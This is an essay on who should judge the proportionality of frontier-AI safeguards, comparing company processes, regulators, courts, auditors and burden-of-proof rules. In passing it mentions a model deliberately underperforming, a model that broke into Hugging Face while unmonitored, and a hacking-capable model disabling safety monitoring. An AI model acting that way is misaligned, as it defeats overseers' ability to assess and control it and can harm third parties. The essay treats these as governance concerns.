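At Anthropic, in-house experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that from rivals, plays a major part in the decision to proceed. This exception is sensible because an executive under pressure will be tempted to believe that a dangerous release adds little.

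Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases. It also approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and who see nearly everything. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so they will normally finish after the executives have decided. Each year another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

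OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group recommends safeguards and tries to keep them as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it considers whether they are necessary as well as sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

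OpenAI arranges outside tests if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Those testers can get considerable access. OpenAI has let some try models with and without safety measures, and others read a model's written reasoning, which may reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. The newspaper said OpenAI had divided the work among existing teams at the end of July, as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported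 to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Proportionality depends on whether anyone still compares risks across those subjects. A model that hacks well might disable the monitoring that the biology safeguards depend on, and specialists who work separately could miss this risk.

### Technical and political judgments

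Deciding whether safeguards are proportionate requires several judgments, which different people can make. Someone has to establish what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable and who should bear the burden of reducing it.

Better evidence could correct estimates of how often an unprotected model would cause a catastrophe, or how much its safeguards reduce that risk. But no experiment can show whether one catastrophe in 10,000 years is rare enough, or whether virologists should lose a useful tool to make everyone else slightly safer. Those are political choices, and the people who would bear the risk or lose the tool have a claim to take part in making them.

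Companies often make these choices by setting thresholds that look technical. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' 2025 policies and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not explained how they set their thresholds. Elon Musk's company xAI published a threshold requiring its models to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. Engineers can measure whether a model meets that limit, but this skill does not qualify them to decide how much dishonesty is acceptable.

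European judges made a similar distinction in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed against the advice of its own scientific committee, and the court upheld the ban. It required a thorough scientific assessment but left the political institutions to decide what level of risk was acceptable, because the scientists had no political responsibility.

Setting a risk limit and testing against it are not entirely separate tasks. Testers who design a trial have to choose between missing more of the dangerous models and flagging more of the harmless ones, and that choice affects how much weight each group's losses get. Whoever sets the risk limit should therefore also say how confident the testers need to be that a model meets it.

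### Six possible judges

The table compares who might make these judgments. Legitimacy here means a recognised right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Best access to the model and its records | Poor; it profits from release | Hours or days | Weak |
| Paid auditor | Good with full access, but few have the expertise | Moderate; the company pays | Weeks | Weak |
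| Independent reviewer | Often expert; access varies | Good, but usually needs the company's permission | Weeks | Weak |
| Regulator | Depends on its staff and legal powers | Good, if protected from industry and political pressure | Weeks or months | Strong when a statute gives it the task |
| Court | Weak on technical questions | Very good | Months or years | Strong on legality, weaker on policy |
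| Public deliberation | Little at first; members need briefing | Good if organisers choose members fairly | Months | Strong if members represent those affected |

Independent reviewers can assess companies' published policies without anyone's permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But such a review covers only what companies say they will do. To check whether a filter was running at a given time, a reviewer needs to see the company's records.

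The US government has more expertise in testing AI models than authority to act on the results. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a significant concentration of technical skill, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 added a review period before release and classified testing by the National Security Agency. But Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order creates no licensing or approval requirement. Officials who concluded that a model was dangerous could not use the order to stop its release. Classifying the tests makes them harder for developers to train for, but it also keeps the public from judging the tests.

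Public deliberation worked rather well in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizen board of non-specialists examined recombinant DNA research in 1976. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some precautions stricter than the national ones. A similar panel would be far too slow to approve each AI model, but it could advise a legislature on a risk limit that would apply to many models for years.

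### The argument over company discretion

One argument for letting companies judge is that they can act quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter controls on Astra within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical. A regulator would first have had to obtain the results, understand them and draft an order. A company's engineers also know how much each safeguard would impair the product, so they can find the least disruptive one that works.

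Companies have sometimes been stricter than their critics expected, too. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical when it could have argued that the model did not qualify, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Governments can also judge badly. A minister might block a model to protect a favoured competitor, or approve one because the army wants it.

The best reply is that the company would bear only part of the damage if it were wrong. Suppose releasing a model now instead of next month adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* mentions a potential $1 trillion stock market listing for OpenAI. A company worth that much can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. If the earlier release earns $500 million, the company still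 gains on average, even though the expected damage is four times what it earns. It therefore has a financial incentive to release early, though an honest chief executive may resist it.

Developers can also misjudge their own models, despite their inside knowledge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

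In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety, and see little reason to treat AI differently. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set thresholds as well as check them. They also doubt that industry bodies can count as independent when leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

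The companies concede much of this. Anthropic's policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

A company can act quickly and has inside knowledge, which are good reasons to let it choose its safeguards and tighten them without asking anyone. They don't justify letting it set the risk limit, which doesn't need to change quickly, or loosen important safeguards on its own authority. Tightening safeguards can also harm people, such as a pharmacologist whose questions a filter blocks, but a reviewer can examine that decision afterwards and the company can reverse it. Loosening them could contribute to irreversible harm, such as a pandemic.

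### Committees, inspectors and auditors

American biology has a working model of local review. Under the NIH guidelines, an institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which assesses projects and sets their containment level. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Members may not review projects they take part in or have a direct financial interest in. OpenAI's advisory group has no comparable seats for outsiders.

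The committees' record is mixed. They bring together people who understand the experiment and people who live near it, and they can adjust precautions to each project. But in 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked hundreds of institutions for minutes and found that some committees rarely or never met. More seriously, Texas A&M University took until 2007 to tell CDC that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis in 2006, and did so only after the group had asked for its records. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post their committees' minutes online, which should at least make inactive committees easier to spot.

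Local committees also have trouble judging dangers that extend far beyond their own institutions. The University of Wisconsin's committee approved Kawaoka's work on transmissible bird flu, although an escaped virus could have killed people far from Wisconsin. An AI company's internal committee would have the same problem with every frontier release. It could usefully assess how well the safeguards fit the model, but someone with a wider mandate would have to set the risk limit.

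Aviation regulators have a mandate to judge safety but struggle to know as much as the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made an automatic flight-control system more powerful, and key FAA engineers later said they had not known about the change. Two crashes involving the system, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over the employees who act for it and introducing penalties for managers who interfere with them.

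An AI regulator would probably have to borrow company staff and equipment too. It would still need enough of its own experts to notice when a developer has left something out, and a rule requiring developers to report every important change to a model after its assessment. The US nuclear regulator goes further and permanently stations its own inspectors at power plants.

Illinois will rely on auditors for its yearly checks from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking.

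These protections are good, but the auditor's task is narrow. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, and the law lets the developer write its own safety framework. A company that follows a weak framework can therefore get a clean report. The most valuable part of the audit may be the required assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. That assessment could help determine whether a reorganisation like OpenAI's has weakened those controls.

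The state will see less than the auditor. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

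Latham & Watkins also expects few suitable auditors at first, since accountants may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. If an auditor has only three possible clients, offending one could cost it a third of its income, even if its fee for each audit doesn't depend on the result. Illinois already plans to charge developers fees for administering the law. The state could use such fees to pay auditors, and assign an auditor to each developer so that no developer could pick a lenient one.

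### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but for dietary supplements, a 1994 law requires the government to prove that a product is unsafe. The agency did not ban supplements containing ephedra, a stimulant used in slimming pills, until 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks and strokes.

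To see what this means for AI, suppose a law allows one catastrophe every 10,000 years, and a developer estimates that its new model, with safeguards, would cause one every 12,000 years. The estimate assumes that monitoring catches 75 per cent of the attackers who get past the filter. Since the risk rises in proportion to the attackers it misses, the model meets the limit only if monitoring catches at least 70 per cent:

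Largest share it may miss: 25% × 12,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30%

The only evidence is a trial in which monitoring caught 15 of 20 red-teamers. If we assume that every catch rate was equally likely before the trial, there is now about a 36 per cent chance that the true rate is below 70 per cent and that the model therefore breaks the limit.

| Who bears the burden | What they must show | What the trial supports | Result |
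|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 95% confidence that the model meets the limit | About 64% | No general release yet |
| Regulator | More than a 50% chance that the model breaks the limit | About 36% | Release |

These two rules would lead to different decisions about every model with a 5 to 50 per cent chance of breaking the limit. Given how poor the tests are, that could be a large share of frontier models.

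The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to run a bigger trial. Catching the same share of about 230 red-teamers would reduce the chance of a breach below 5 per cent and allow release. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer may do better by testing as little as possible, because a thorough trial could give the regulator the proof it needs.

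If the monitoring does catch 75 per cent, making the developer prove safety means that researchers and patients wait while the company repeats a test its model was always going to pass. A small company may not be able to afford the test. Giving vetted users access in the meantime would reduce the harm from the delay. A reasonable law could leave the burden of proof on the regulator for most models and move it to the developer once there is positive evidence of a catastrophic capability. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training continues would place the burden on developers even earlier.

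### How closely should a reviewer check?

A reviewer can redo a developer's analysis or look only for glaring mistakes. Lawyers call the second approach deference, and EU courts use a strong form of it for complex policy decisions. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers and sellers of veterinary medicines challenged a European ban on giving livestock five hormones. They argued that the ban would create a black market, that informing consumers would have been enough, and that traders would suffer excessive losses. The Court of Justice repeated the usual requirements of necessity and balance but upheld the ban, saying it would overturn such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective.

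A court using that standard would probably uphold a regulator's refusal to approve the borderline model, because a 36 per cent chance of breaking a legal limit is a sensible ground for refusal. If the law left the choice to the regulator, the court would probably uphold an approval too. Deference leaves the decision with the body that made it, so it is justified only to the extent that the body has a good claim to decide.

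In *Fedesa*, the court deferred because the European treaties had given the legislature political responsibility for agriculture. An AI company has no such responsibility. If a regulator applied the "manifestly inappropriate" standard to a developer's safety case, it would have to accept the estimate of 75 per cent, because that is not an absurd reading of 15 catches in 20. The model would then go on sale even if the law required the developer to prove safety, so light review can remove the burden of proof in practice.

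The regulator should therefore check the evidence on capabilities and safeguards closely, for instance by repeating the monitoring trial with its own red-teamers. It can give the developer more freedom to choose safeguards, provided that they keep the risk below the limit and the developer publishes how much legitimate work each option would block. Biologists and patients, who have no vote inside the company, could then object to the regulator about a needlessly broad filter.
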